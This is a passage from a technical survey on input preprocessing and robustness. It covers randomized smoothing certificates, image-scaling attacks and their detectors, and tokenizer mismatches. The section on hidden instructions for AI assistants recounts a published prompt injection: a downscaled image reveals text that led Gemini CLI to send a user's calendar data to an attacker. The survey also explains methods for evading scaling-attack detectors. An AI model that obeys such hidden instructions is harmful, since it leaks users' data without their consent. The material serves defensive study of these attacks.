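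If σ stays fixed, the l∞ guarantee shrinks as the image grows. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proved that the largest certifiable l∞ radius then falls in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of values. This holds for every distribution in a wide class of methods that add independent noise to each value. The l2 radius of 2.0 on the 896-pixel image guarantees an l∞ radius of only 0.33 grey levels, so it does not cover a one-level change to every pixel.

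Sampling noise at full resolution also takes a lot of computation. The phone photograph has 36 million values, so 100,000 noisy copies would require 3.6 trillion random numbers. With disjoint averaging, the equivalence above lets the software add the weaker noise after downscaling, which requires only 15 billion random numbers. *LipNeXt* notes that the computation needed for smoothing has limited most evaluations to at most 1,000 images, even at ordinary network resolutions. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* replaces most of the sampling with calculations on the much smaller set of label probabilities, and reports speedups of up to 494 times on small devices such as the Raspberry Pi 4. That makes certification more practical in production, but a radius on the network's input still needs the same conversion before it applies to the camera image.

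### Certifying one image from two smaller ones

Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing*, use downscaling as part of the certification method. They divide the image into blocks of 2 by 2 pixels. The two pixels on one diagonal of each block go into the first sub-image, and the other two go into the second. Each sub-image receives its own noise and its own classifier, and the method returns the label with the highest total probability. (*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) is a separate method, concerned with the choice of noise variance.)

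Let p₁ and p₂ be lower bounds on the probability of the winning label for the two classifiers. To change the result, an attacker needs edits δ₁ and δ₂ to the two sub-images with

‖δ₁‖ + ‖δ₂‖ ≥ σ(Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

Because the sub-images share no pixels, the size of the complete edit is √(‖δ₁‖² + ‖δ₂‖²). For a given sum, this is smallest when the two parts are equal, which gives a certified radius on the original image of

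R = (σ/√2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) + Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

If both probabilities are 97.7% and σ is 0.25, R is 0.71, compared with 0.5 for ordinary smoothing at the same probability. A classifier that used only one sub-image would also have a radius of 0.5 for the pixels it reads, but it would ignore the other half of the image. Together, the two classifiers use every pixel, and an attacker has to overcome both.

Xia and colleagues present their method as a remedy for an upper limit on the l2 radius that falls in proportion to 1/√d. Their formula for the limit multiplies 1/√d by the distance within which most of the noise lies. For Gaussian noise with a fixed σ, this distance grows in proportion to √d, so the two factors cancel. Their plot of the decline sets σ to 1/√d, so the noise becomes weaker as the image grows. At equal σ and equal probabilities, the advantage of their method is a factor of √2 at every resolution.

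The table compares certified accuracy at an l2 radius of 0.5. Ordinary smoothing uses the better of two noise levels, and the dual method uses weaker noise (σ of 0.18 or 0.36).

| Training method | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, dual | ImageNet, ordinary | ImageNet, dual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 42.4% | 50.2% | 48.4% | 52.0% |
| Consistency regularization | 57.2% | 59.2% | 54.0% | 58.4% |
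| Diffusion denoising | 57.8% | 63.1% | 46.2% | 53.4% |

The results depend on the noise levels. With the same levels as ordinary smoothing (0.25 or 0.50), the dual method with consistency regularization reached 44.6% on ImageNet, compared with 54.0% for ordinary smoothing. The ImageNet tests used 500 images, so a difference of 0.4 points is two images.

At a radius of 2.0, the dual method certified 21.0% of ImageNet pictures after training with Gaussian noise. Ordinary smoothing certified none, because with σ = 0.5 and 100,000 samples it cannot certify a radius above about 1.9, even if every sample gets the same label. Cohen and colleagues had already certified 19% at that radius by using σ = 1.0, so the real improvement is about two percentage points.

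The theorem's proof requires each classifier to depend only on its own sub-image. For the diffusion results, however, Xia and colleagues recombine the two noisy sub-images before denoising to remove noise more effectively, so an edit to one half can affect what both classifiers receive. They argue that an adversarial edit has little influence on the denoiser, but without a bound on that influence, the figures in the last row of the table are estimates of robustness, not certificates.

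## Image-scaling attacks and defences

In an image-scaling attack, the attacker works out which source pixels a resize function reads and changes only those. If the function reads few enough of the pixels, a large photograph that still looks like a sheep to a person can shrink to a photograph of a wolf, and the network classifies the smaller image.

### Hiding one picture inside another

*Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* introduced the attack in 2017 with pictures of sheep that became a wolf and a lynx after downscaling. The examples worked against bilinear resizing, then the default in most deep-learning frameworks. Software to build such pictures automatically was still in development. Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, automated the attack by turning it into an optimization problem.

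Let S be the source picture and T the target picture, which already has the size that the network expects. The attacker adds an edit Δ to S and wants the result, A = S + Δ, to meet two aims:

- A looks like S to a person.
- The downscaled version of A looks like T.

Xiao and colleagues express these aims as

minimize ‖Δ‖₂ subject to ‖scale(S + Δ) − T‖∞ ≤ ε,

with every pixel of A in the valid range. In their tests, ε was 1% of that range, or about 2.5 grey levels. Because resizing is linear, standard software can find the smallest edit. Solving for one column or row at a time makes the calculation faster and slightly less precise. In an easier variant, the attacker chooses only T and accepts a large picture that may show nothing meaningful.

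The attacker needs to know the resize algorithm and the output size, but not the network's weights or training data. The algorithm and size are not hard to guess, because popular networks use few input sizes and popular libraries offer few resize functions. For services that hide both, Xiao and colleagues covered 600 combinations of size, library and kernel with 150 test images.

They then took 935 photographs, none of which showed a sheep or a similar animal, hid the same image of a sheep in each, and sent them to four commercial image-recognition services. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent gave "sheep" or "goat" as the most confident label every time. Microsoft Azure returns several tags per photograph, and for more than 60% of them it returned "sheep" with a confidence above 0.9. Baidu, Aliyun and Tencent confirmed the problem and began work on fixes, and Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed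 possible solutions.

The attack has practical limits. Hiding a black target in a white source image leaves visible dark dots. Cropping, rotating or filtering the image before resizing disturbs the hidden target, unless the attacker knows about these steps and allows for them.

### The share of pixels that matters

In 2020, Quiring, Klein and colleagues, in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, traced the attack to two numbers, the scaling ratio N and the kernel width k. A picture with M pixels shrinks to M/N² pixels, and each of these reads at most k² source pixels. The function therefore reads at most M·k²/N² different source pixels, which gives the bound

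share of source pixels read ≤ k²/N².

Quiring and colleagues illustrated it by hiding a cat in another picture at a ratio of 4:

| Kernel width | Fixed-width example | Largest possible share | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nearest-neighbour | 1/16 (6.25%) | The cat is invisible at full size |
| 2 | Bilinear | 4/16 (25%) | The cat shows through |
| 4 | Bicubic | 16/16 (100%) | The edit affects every pixel and the attack fails |

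An attacker can usually choose the picture's size, and therefore the scaling ratio. At a ratio of 8, even a fixed-width bicubic kernel reads at most a quarter of the source pixels. *Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* suggested bicubic resizing as more robust, but the bound shows that this advantage disappears as pictures grow. On the phone photograph, a fixed-width bicubic kernel reads under 7% of the pixels, and a nearest-neighbour kernel reads 0.4%.

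The true share can be much smaller than the bound. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* points out that OpenCV and TensorFlow effectively use nearest-neighbour resizing when the ratio is an odd whole number. With half-pixel centres, every sampling point then falls exactly on a source pixel, so the bilinear and bicubic kernels give that pixel a weight of 1 and its neighbours 0. At a ratio of 5, this reduces the share for bilinear resizing from 4/25 to 1/25.

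Antialiasing removes the weakness that image-scaling attacks exploit. Pillow's bilinear kernel, for example, has a width k of 2N at a downscaling ratio of N, so k²/N² is always 4. When this value is above 1, the windows overlap and each source pixel contributes to several output pixels. An attacker who edits a source pixel to control one output pixel then has to compensate for its effect on the others.

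### What viewers noticed

Quiring and colleagues tested the attack on VGG19, a standard ImageNet classifier that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. They drew 600 source images from ImageNet, 120 for each of five ranges of scaling ratio between 2 and 10, and paired each with a random target from a different class. An attack succeeded on the downscaled image if the network's five most likely labels for that image and for the target had at least one in common. Attacks on the nearest-neighbour, bilinear and bicubic functions of OpenCV, TensorFlow and Pillow succeeded reliably by this measure. The success rate dropped only for Pillow's bilinear function, to 87%, because the attack software could not always find a suitable edit.

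Thirty-six people judged whether the large picture still looked like the source. Each saw three attack images from every range of ratios and said which of three classes they could recognize: the source's, the target's or an unrelated one. The attack succeeded if the person chose only the source's class. With OpenCV and TensorFlow, participants missed most attacks once the ratio exceeded 5. With Pillow's bilinear and bicubic functions, they noticed the hidden class every time. The study probably overstates how much a casual viewer would notice, because the list of answers included the hidden class.

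Pillow's nearest-neighbour function is as vulnerable as the others because nearest-neighbour kernels never widen. A team using Pillow is therefore safe from this attack only if it checks which kernel its code selects.

### A true certificate for the wrong picture

Suppose a network labels the downscaled sheep correctly and has a certified l2 radius of 0.5 around that tensor. The attack image A downscales to the wolf, which the network labels "wolf". The sheep's certificate remains true because the wolf's tensor lies far outside the certified ball. If the system also certifies each picture it receives, it may report a large radius for "wolf", and that certificate is also true. However, the "wolf" certificate applies to a picture the person never saw, as in the transparency attacks on image files. A more robust network would not help.

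A radius converted to the large picture with the resize gain also holds for attack images, but it does not measure how easily a person can see an edit. Suppose a picture of 896 by 896 pixels is downscaled by a factor of 4 to 224 by 224, and the result differs from the target by a root mean square of 0.3 on the 0–1 scale, or about 77 grey levels. The l2 distance between the two small images is then 388 × 0.3 = 116. If the resize gain is G, the attacker's edit to the large picture must have an l2 size of at least 116/G.

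| Method at ratio 4 | Gain G | Converted radius | Smallest possible edit | Average change to the large picture | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 0.5 | 116 | 19 levels | 22.5 dB |
| Bilinear, fixed width | 0.5 | 1.0 | 233 | 38 levels | 16.5 dB |
| Area | 0.25 | 2.0 | 466 | 77 levels | 10.5 dB |

In all three rows, the edit is 233 times the converted radius, because the gain affects both numbers equally. By the certificate's measure, the three methods are therefore equally far from failure, but they differ greatly in how visible the edit is. Quiring and colleagues treated a PSNR above 25 dB as a strong match between two images and counted an attack as a failure below 15 dB. By that standard, this attack fails with area resizing and is nearly hidden with nearest-neighbour resizing.

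For larger pictures, at a ratio of 10, the smallest edit against nearest-neighbour resizing is still 116, but the average change falls to 8 grey levels and the PSNR rises to 30.5 dB. The edit is much harder to see, even though it is just as far outside the certified radius.

In general, the average change to the large picture is at least the average change to the small one divided by G·N. Area resizing has a gain G of 1/N, so G·N is 1 and the large picture must change at least as much, on average, as the small one. Pillow's antialiased bilinear and bicubic kernels have almost the same gain at this ratio, which fits what the participants saw. The bound doesn't restrict where the change is, and a person may overlook a large change in a busy texture.

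### Averaging and filtering

Quiring and colleagues recommend area scaling where its uniform averaging does not harm later steps. They tried to defeat it in two ways, by slightly changing every pixel in a block and by setting as few pixels as possible to black or white. Both attacks always produced the target after downscaling, but the hidden picture was visible every time. The average PSNR was 8.6 dB for the small changes and 6.7 dB for the extreme ones, which typically altered about half the pixels. Choosing the source picture that best suited each target raised these figures to only 16 and 12 dB.

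They also attacked Pillow at ratios between 4 and 5. To keep the edit inconspicuous, they limited the attack to changing two pixels freely in each window and the others by at most 10 levels. The success rate fell to zero with bilinear scaling and to 0.83%, or one image in 120, with bicubic scaling. That one image showed obvious traces of the target.

Area scaling weakens an edit without removing it, so the network may not return the correct label either. Suppose someone builds an attack image for nearest-neighbour resizing at a ratio of 4, but the system uses area scaling. The attack changes one pixel in each block of 16, so the block's average moves by a sixteenth of that change. For the two pictures above, the average shift is 4.8 levels and the l2 distance is 7.3, far more than a certified radius of 0.5.

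An l∞ certificate works better at high ratios. At a ratio of 4, one output value can move by almost 16 levels, about twice what an 8/255 certificate covers. At a ratio of 6, each block has 36 pixels, so no output can move by more than 7.1 levels, or 8 after rounding. The 8/255 certificate for the unedited picture then also covers the attack image, so the system is guaranteed to return the original label.

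For systems that must keep a vulnerable resize function, Quiring and colleagues designed two filters that run before it. The selective median filter replaces each pixel that the resize function will read with the median of a surrounding window 2N pixels wide and high. It excludes the other pixels in the window that the function will read, since an attacker may have edited those too. The selective random filter instead copies a random pixel from the window, which is faster but adds noise.

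With either filter, the network gave none of the attack images the target's label. The table shows how often its prediction matched the one for the original image.

| Filter | Attack images | Unmodified images |
|---|---|---|
| Selective median | 99.6–100% | 98.9–99.6% |
| Selective random | 88.1–97.7% | 89.1–98.0% |

An attacker has to change about half of the pixels in a window to defeat the median filter. Quiring and colleagues found that such attacks began to change the label when the attacker could alter about 40% of each window, but altering 20% already left clear traces. Both filters ran almost ten times faster than VGG19.

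A team that adds a filter to production also has to add it to the preprocessing used for verification. The median filter suits l∞ certificates because changing every pixel by at most e changes a median by at most e. An 8/255 certificate on the filtered and downscaled picture therefore still guarantees 8/255 on the source if the downscaling kernel has no negative weights. The random filter can produce a different tensor each time it processes the same file, so a certificate around one tensor may not cover the next.

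### Detecting attack images

Filters and area scaling block an attack without revealing that someone attempted one. A team checking a public collection of training images therefore needs a detector, especially because an attacker can use downscaling to hide a backdoor trigger. The trigger is a small pattern that teaches the network to give a chosen label whenever the pattern appears.

*On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* compares two approaches. Frequency methods look for peaks in the picture's frequency spectrum, which the regular spacing of the edited pixels produces at positions the defender can calculate from the source and target sizes. Spatial methods compare the picture with an altered copy, such as a filtered version or one that has been shrunk and enlarged again. Shrinking and enlarging the picture makes a hidden picture fill the whole frame.

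The study used 585 attack images for each vulnerable resize function and the same number of ordinary images. It set its thresholds for a target false alarm rate of 1%. The table gives the average accuracy, where guessing would score 50%.

| Detection method | Whole picture replaced | Small trigger added |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from expected frequency peaks | 100% | 81.0% |
| Strength at expected frequency peaks | 99.9% | 89.8% |
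| Comparison with a median-filtered copy | 99.8% | 50.2% |
| Shrinking and enlarging, compared by PSNR | 98.5% | 49.7% |
| Filter comparison on the relevant pixels of each patch | 96.5% | 76.4% |
| Earlier method that counts frequency peaks | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The earlier method failed because ordinary pictures can have frequency peaks of their own. A car's radiator grille is enough to produce them.

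Attackers who know about the frequency methods can evade them. Adding decoy peaks reduced the accuracy of the distance method to 61.9%, while 99.3% of the hidden pictures still worked. Weakening the telltale frequencies reduced the accuracy of the strength method to 63.1%, but also lowered the attack's success rate to 83.7% and made the large picture look worse. Triggers were easier to conceal because weakening the frequencies barely affected how well they worked.

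The study concludes that spatial methods withstand such attackers when the whole picture changes, because enlarging uses every pixel of the small picture and the attacker cannot hide the target again. It bases this conclusion on an analysis of the enlarging functions and the earlier tests of the filters, not on a new attack. For small triggers, an attacker might avoid detection by spreading the pattern over several patches, which the study did not test. It recommends combining both kinds of detector with a defence that blocks the attack.

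### Attacking the resizer and the network together

All these defences assume the attacker wants to hide an entire picture. Gao, Shumailov and Fawaz (2022), in *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks*, hid an adversarial perturbation instead. The perturbation changes the downscaled image only slightly, so the edit to the full-size image can be slight too.

Gao and colleagues started from attacks such as HopSkipJump, which need only the final label. HopSkipJump begins with a misclassified image and moves it towards the original, staying close to the boundary where the label changes. At each step it tests random noise to estimate the best direction. Applied directly to a large picture, it wastes much of that noise on pixels that the resize function ignores. Gao and colleagues instead generated the noise at the size of the resized picture and mapped it back to the source pixels that influence the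 result.

One experiment used 1,000 photographs of faces and a network that classifies whether the mouth is slightly open. The system resized pictures with OpenCV's bilinear function. Gao and colleagues divided each l2 perturbation by the scaling ratio to compare pictures of different sizes. The fourth column below undoes this division. All results are for 20,000 queries.

| Picture size | Scaling ratio | Median l2, divided by ratio | Median l2, undivided | Success within a divided l2 of 2.0 |
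|---|---|---|---|---|
| 224 by 224 | 1 | 3.58 | 3.58 | 18.3% |
| 672 by 672 | 3 | 1.17 | 3.51 | 86.2% |
| 1,120 by 1,120 | 5 | 0.70 | 3.50 | 100% |

The success rate rises steeply with picture size, yet the undivided perturbation hardly changes. At these odd ratios, the resizing function copies single pixels and has an l2 gain of 1, so a perturbation of 3.5 on the small picture requires one of about 3.5 on the large picture. The resize also leaves a certified radius unchanged, so a valid certificate rules out both the joint attack and the ordinary one within that radius. The attack is easier to conceal on the larger picture because the same perturbation is spread over 9 or 25 times as many pixels. Gao and colleagues therefore expect no such benefit in l∞.

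Gao and colleagues then tested five defences: the median and random filters of Quiring and colleagues, and three detectors by other researchers. The median filter is strong against hidden photographs because the attacker has to change many pixels by a large amount. An adversarial perturbation only has to shift the median slightly, so the attacker can change fewer pixels. The filter still slowed the attack at first, because moving one outlying pixel further out doesn't change the median. Gao and colleagues solved this by using a weighted average instead of the median to estimate the search direction.

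The next table shows results for 1,000 ImageNet pictures of 672 by 672 pixels and a ResNet-50 classifier, again with 20,000 queries.

| Attack | Median l2, divided by ratio | Success within 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone, at 224 by 224 | 0.94 | 53% |
| Full system without a defence | 0.28 | 90% |
| Full system with the median filter | 0.68 | 67% |
| The same, without the weighted average | 2.31 | 34% |

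The median filter reduced the attack's success from 90% to 67%, but the filtered system was still easier to attack than the network alone, so Gao and colleagues count the filter as circumvented. All three detectors also failed, because the perturbations were too small to produce the differences these detectors rely on. One of them, the peak-counting method, had done no better than guessing even against ordinary scaling attacks. The 2023 study did not test its stronger detectors against the joint attack.

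Of the five defences, only the random filter withstood attack, even when the attacker had full access to the network. Averaged over its random choices, it weights all pixels in a window equally, as area scaling does. Gao and colleagues therefore advise developers to use resize functions that are robust by design and to avoid add-on defences. Area scaling was not among the five, so their finding that most scaling defences fail does not extend to it.

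They also tested a commercial image-analysis service with 100 pictures. Each picture took 3,000 queries and cost $1.18. The joint attack succeeded on 51.7% of the pictures and the ordinary attack on 21.8%, both within a divided l2 of 2.0.

### Hidden instructions for AI assistants

Many newer models accept images of different sizes, but the software around them may still shrink large uploads. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, published by the security firm Trail of Bits in August 2025, describes images that reveal written instructions when downscaled. The model reads the instructions and may follow them as if they came from the user, an attack known as prompt injection.

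In the main demonstration, a user gave a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. The picture contained hidden instructions to send the user's calendar data to an attacker's email address through Zapier, a service that connects applications. The assistant followed them without asking for confirmation. Trail of Bits also succeeded against Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark. It first had to identify each system's resize function, because a picture made for one may not work with another.

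The user has little chance of noticing the attack. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size image, not the smaller one that the model received. The trade publication SecurityWeek notes that people using a command-line tool may not see the rescaled image at all.

Google's response is available only second-hand, in a market-news summary by AllMind. According to the summary, Google acknowledged the research but did not consider it a vulnerability in the default product, because the user first has to turn off a safeguard. Trail of Bits had used the standard configuration for the Zapier connection, which sets Gemini CLI to trust every request to that service. Both descriptions can be accurate, since one concerns Google's default and the other Zapier's. The setting explains why the assistant acted without permission, but it does not affect whether the downscaled picture contains text that the user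 never saw.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of downscaling them. Where downscaling is necessary, it recommends showing users the picture that the model receives and asking for explicit confirmation before text in a picture can trigger a sensitive action. It also advises against relying on the least vulnerable resize function. This seems to conflict with the case for area scaling, but the evidence for area scaling comes from attempts to hide whole photographs. A line of text covers less of the picture and needs only enough contrast for the model to read it. Area scaling would preserve such text even when it is too faint for a person to notice.

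A certificate of robustness to small perturbations would not prevent this attack, because the model reads the downscaled text correctly. The damage depends on what the system then lets the model do. Black Hat Europe's *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems* (2025), the summary of a later conference talk on the same work, recommends designs that restrict the model's actions, such as the "action selector" pattern, which lets the model choose only from an approved list. The talk also extended the search for hidden instructions to audio conversion and dithering, which imitates missing colours with patterns of dots.

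### Perturbations that resizing activates

Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CAA*, developed an attack image that shows the same object before and after downscaling, so a preview would reveal nothing unusual. The image combines a coarse perturbation that misleads the network with a fine one that counteracts it. Downscaling and JPEG compression remove fine detail, so the coarse perturbation takes effect only after one of these steps.

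Zou and colleagues targeted a system that inspects images before processing them. They built the perturbations with their own network and did not need to know the target network, its detector or its exact preprocessing. The standard version of the attack changed no pixel by more than 16 grey levels. The default test images were 448 by 448 pixels and were both downscaled and JPEG-compressed at quality 50.

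Before preprocessing, separate networks used to check the labels still classified more than 63% of the attack images correctly on average, or 84% if those networks had adversarial training. A detector of adversarial examples failed to flag 89.2% of the images, about four times the share for earlier attacks. After preprocessing, the robust target models misclassified up to 96.3% of the images on average.

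Area scaling does not prevent this attack, because averaging pixels removes the pattern that kept the picture harmless. Zou and colleagues tested it with three other resize methods and found that the attack did not depend on a particular one.

An l∞ certificate can help because this attack keeps each pixel change small. If the resize kernel has no negative weights and downscaling is the only trigger, a certificate of radius 16/255 around the clean downscaled image would rule out the standard attack, but a radius of 8/255 might not. JPEG compression adds errors that the radius would also have to cover. A second version of the attack removes the limit on the fine pattern, so the 16/255 guarantee does not apply to it.

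The order of the checks also matters, because the camouflage works only if the detector examines the picture before preprocessing. A detector that shrank the picture first would activate the attack itself, so running the detector on the tensor that enters the network removes this advantage. Zou and colleagues acknowledge that their image acts like an ordinary adversarial example after preprocessing, and their comparison implies that the detector caught roughly three-quarters of those.

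## How tokenizers work and where two copies differ

Text systems run a string through several programs before the network receives any numbers. In most of these programs, a small edit to the string either has no effect on the output or replaces whole tokens.

### From a string to token numbers

The sentence "The café opens at 10." has 21 characters. It normally arrives as 22 bytes because UTF-8, the usual encoding, stores é as two bytes.

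| Stage | Effect on the sentence | How two copies can differ |
|---|---|---|
| Byte decoding | Turns bytes into characters | Code that assumes the older Latin-1 encoding reads é as Ã© |
| Unicode normalization | NFC stores é as one character, even if it arrived as e plus a separate accent | NFKC also converts variants such as full-width digits, and some pipelines skip this stage |
| Lower-casing and accent stripping | Gives "the cafe opens at 10." | Many models keep capitals and accents |
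| Splitting | A regular expression (a text pattern) cuts the original into "The", " café", " opens", " at", " ", "10" and "." | Another expression separates "1" from "0" |
| Subword merging | Turns each piece into one or more tokens | The merge rules or vocabulary may differ |
| Special tokens | Adds markers, such as one for the start of the text | One copy may add the start marker twice |
| Chat template | Adds markers that show who is speaking | Templates may differ by a space or line break |
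| Truncation and padding | Cuts long sequences and fills up short ones | The length limit or the side may differ |

The chat template often runs first, on the string, although the table lists it near the end. *The Foundations of Tokenization* (2024) describes a tokenizer as two maps, one from strings to token sequences and one back. The forward map is part of the preprocessing map P.

### Byte-pair encoding step by step

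Byte-pair encoding (BPE), used by the GPT and Llama models, learns its vocabulary from a training text. It starts with single bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. The order of the merges becomes a priority list.

To encode new text, the tokenizer repeatedly applies the highest-priority rule that fits, at the leftmost place where it fits, until no rule fits (Berglund and van der Merwe, 2023, *Formalizing BPE Tokenization*). The table shows six rules applied to "station" and to a version with one wrong letter.

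| Rule | "station" | "statiom" |
|---|---|---|
| Start | s, t, a, t, i, o, n | s, t, a, t, i, o, m |
| 1. o + n | s, t, a, t, i, on | no change |
| 2. i + on | s, t, a, t, ion | no change |
| 3. t + ion | s, t, a, tion | no change |
| 4. a + tion | s, t, ation | no change |
| 5. s + t | st, ation | st, a, t, i, o, m |
| 6. st + ation | station | no change |

The wrong letter prevents the first merge and every later merge that depends on its result. One token becomes six, so an edit distance of 1 in characters becomes 6 in tokens (one substitution and five insertions). The effect of inserting a letter varies. For example, "stations" gives two tokens and "stattion" gives four.

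Every token after the misspelled word also shifts five places later. If the text already filled a 512-token limit, truncation removes the last five tokens, even though the typo may be hundreds of words earlier.

WordPiece, which BERT uses, takes the longest vocabulary item that matches the start of a word, then repeats this on the rest. Unigram gives each token a probability and chooses the split whose token probabilities have the highest product. Under either method, changing one letter can also break a common word into several tokens.

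### How far one change can spread

Berglund and van der Merwe proved that, in a properly built table, adding text to the end of a string can change at most as many of the string's last tokens as there are rules. In such a table, earlier rules create the pieces that later rules use, and each rule in turn can cross at most one more token boundary. The first four rules above reach this limit, since "atio" is four tokens and adding "n" merges all five letters into one.

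That limit is very loose for GPT-2, which has 50,000 rules. *The Left Ripple of Byte-Pair Encoding* (Nidhögg, 2026) computes the exact reach and finds that added text can affect the tokens of at most the last 129 bytes.

Text added at the start can shift token boundaries any distance away. Suppose the only rule joins two spaces. Eight spaces give four double-space tokens, and adding a ninth at the front gives four doubles and a single. Every boundary moves relative to the original spaces, but the list grows by only one token. Nidhögg showed that in tables like GPT-2's, the reach is unlimited exactly when some rule can join a token to a copy of itself. GPT-2 has 244 such rules. In Llama 3 and two of OpenAI's newer tokenizers, the first rule joins two spaces.

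The edit distance between the two token sequences stays finite. With m rules in the same kind of table, one inserted, deleted or replaced character changes it by at most

(m + 1)(m + 2)/2.

This formula gives a bound of 28 for the six-rule table and about 1.25 billion for GPT-2, which is too large to be useful in practice. The true maximum for GPT-2 may be far smaller, but a much tighter bound would have to depend on more than the number of rules, because Nidhögg constructed tables whose worst case grows roughly as m²/10 for m rules.

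The splitting stage confines most damage to a single piece of text, because merges happen separately within each piece. An English typo therefore usually affects one word. Pieces can still be long, since Thai, Chinese and Japanese do not put spaces between words, and compressed program code often has no spaces either. An edit such as deleting a space can also change the split. Nidhögg's figures describe only the merging stage.

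In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) found that replacing random characters caused 4 to 10 times as much token edit distance as deleting random words at the same error rate. Their fitted curves for nine sentence-embedding models imply that deleting 10% of words leaves 85–87% of the original score on a sentence-similarity test, while replacing 10% of characters leaves 42–57%. Part of this gap arises because the same rate produces more edits when applied to characters than to words. Replacing 10% of characters damages about 41% of five-letter words.

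### Documented differences between tokenizers

*Fixing Mistral-Common vs Hugging Face Tokenizer Mismatch*, a Mistral AI discussion on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes an error in the expression that the Hugging Face version of the tokenizer used to split text. Mistral's own library turns the quoted word 'The' into three tokens: a quotation mark, "The" and another quotation mark. The Hugging Face version produced four because its expression wrongly treated the opening 'T as a contraction ending, like the 't in "isn't", and split the word into "T" and "he". The wrong expression also kept up to three digits together, where the correct one separates them, and it split a letter from its accent when the accent was stored as a separate character.

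Mistral AI found a discrepancy in under 1% of tokens. Transformers' *Patch Release v4.57.2* included a fix in November 2025, but developers had already trained other models with the faulty version. Switching those models to the official expression creates a new mismatch, because they learned from the faulty tokens. Mistral AI expected further training to reduce the effect, though learning might be slower and the results worse.

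Two versions of a tokenizer in the same library can split the same text very differently. In *use_fast=False tokenizer broken*, a user encoded ".wizards.NOT.RELEASE.APPLICATION" with both versions of Mistral Nemo's tokenizer. The fast version returned 4 tokens. The slow version, which had an outdated regular expression for splitting text, returned 11, none of which matched the fast version's.

Converting a model to another file format can lose the expression. llama.cpp, a program for running language models on ordinary computers, needs converted files. In *Have these quants had their pre-tokenizer fixed?*, smcleod reported that many Llama 3 conversions did not specify a splitting method. llama.cpp then used a default and warned that "generation quality will be degraded". *llama : fix BPE pre-tokenization* added the missing support. *tokenizer : BPE fixes* added random tests and corrected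 how llama.cpp handles Unicode spaces for DeepSeek models and punctuation for Falcon.

llama.cpp split HTML tags and runs of spaces incorrectly for Google's Gemma models because it failed to recognize some added tokens, which developers put into a vocabulary by hand. To fix this, users had to update the program and convert their model files again. After the fix, the Hugging Face tokenizer still differed from llama.cpp and Google's SentencePiece library on long runs of spaces, because it preferred a 16-space token to longer ones.

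A prompt can end up with two start markers when two components, each correct on its own, both add one. In Mistral AI's example, the Hugging Face tokenizer adds the marker automatically, and Mistral's chat templates also begin with it. A program that applies the template and then tokenizes the result with default settings can therefore produce two markers, which shifts every later token by one position.

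Chat templates can differ by a single space. Mistral AI's *Tokenization* shows a space before the instruction marker in its version 1 template and none in version 2, so the same words can produce different tokens depending on which template the production server applies. *Demystifying Mistral's Instruct Tokenization & Chat Templates*, also from Mistral AI, explains that Mistral's library converts a request directly into token numbers, whereas Transformers first builds a string. Rocketknight1, in *Align tokenizer with mistral-common*, proposed changes to make the two agree. Building a string is also risky because a user can type the text of a marker, which many tokenizers will turn into the real special token.

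Truncation can change a sequence even when every token is correct. Suppose a text has 600 tokens and the limit is 512. One copy keeps tokens 1–512 and another keeps 89–600. The two outputs share 424 tokens, but each shared token is 88 positions earlier in the second. It also matters whether the software cuts the text before or after tokenizing it. Berglund and van der Merwe proved that a BPE sequence cut between tokens is still the correct encoding of the remaining text. Cutting the string before tokenizing can split a word, so that "station" is cut to "stati" and then tokenized as st, a, t and i.

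Even the merging procedure can be read in two ways. After each merge, a program can look again for the highest-priority rule, or it can first apply the current rule everywhere. With the rules ab + a and a + b, in that order, the string "abababab" becomes aba, b, aba, b under the first reading and ab, ab, ab, ab under the second. Nidhögg proved that the readings agree whenever every rule that creates a token comes before the rules that use it, as in GPT-2's table. *Train It and Forget It* (2025) tested larger changes by swapping the encoding algorithm after training, and found significant performance losses with some of the replacements.

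Other differences don't change the tokens. If a merge table contains only the rules a + b, c + d and ab + cd, swapping the first two changes the file but not the encoding of any string. Berglund, Martens and van der Merwe (2024), in *Constructing a BPE Tokenization DFA*, converted BPE into a finite automaton, a simple state machine, which makes it possible to check whether two tables produce the same tokens for every string. Zai and Klampanos (2026) wrote faster code to replace the kind of regular expression that Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 use to split text, and the results were identical in their tests.

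### Why tokenizing decoded text can change the tokens

Converting tokens to text and back may not return the original tokens. In the six-rule table, the single token "station" and the pair "st", "ation" both decode to "station", but the encoder always returns the single token. A language model chooses its output one token at a time, so it can produce the pair. *T1* (2026), which describes a training system for agents that use a command line, defines token drift as what happens when encoding fails to reverse decoding in this way.

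The problem matters in reinforcement learning, where a model generates a response (a rollout), a program scores it, and training makes the tokens of successful responses more likely. If the software stores only the text and encodes it again, it may train on tokens the model never generated. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift* gives the example of a model that generates "HAVING" as the tokens H and AVING, but encoding the text again produces HAV and ING.

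*How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?* (Dong and Qin, 2026) measures how often encoding a response's text again changes its tokens. The study sampled 2,048 responses from each of four models in three settings. The highest rate was 5.2% of responses, from the small Qwen2.5-0.5B model on school mathematics problems. For the other three models, the rate was at most 0.39%. In every setting, the differences affected at most 0.08% of tokens. Of 274 stretches that differed, re-encoding merged tokens that the model had produced separately in 201, moved a token boundary in 65 and split a token in 8.

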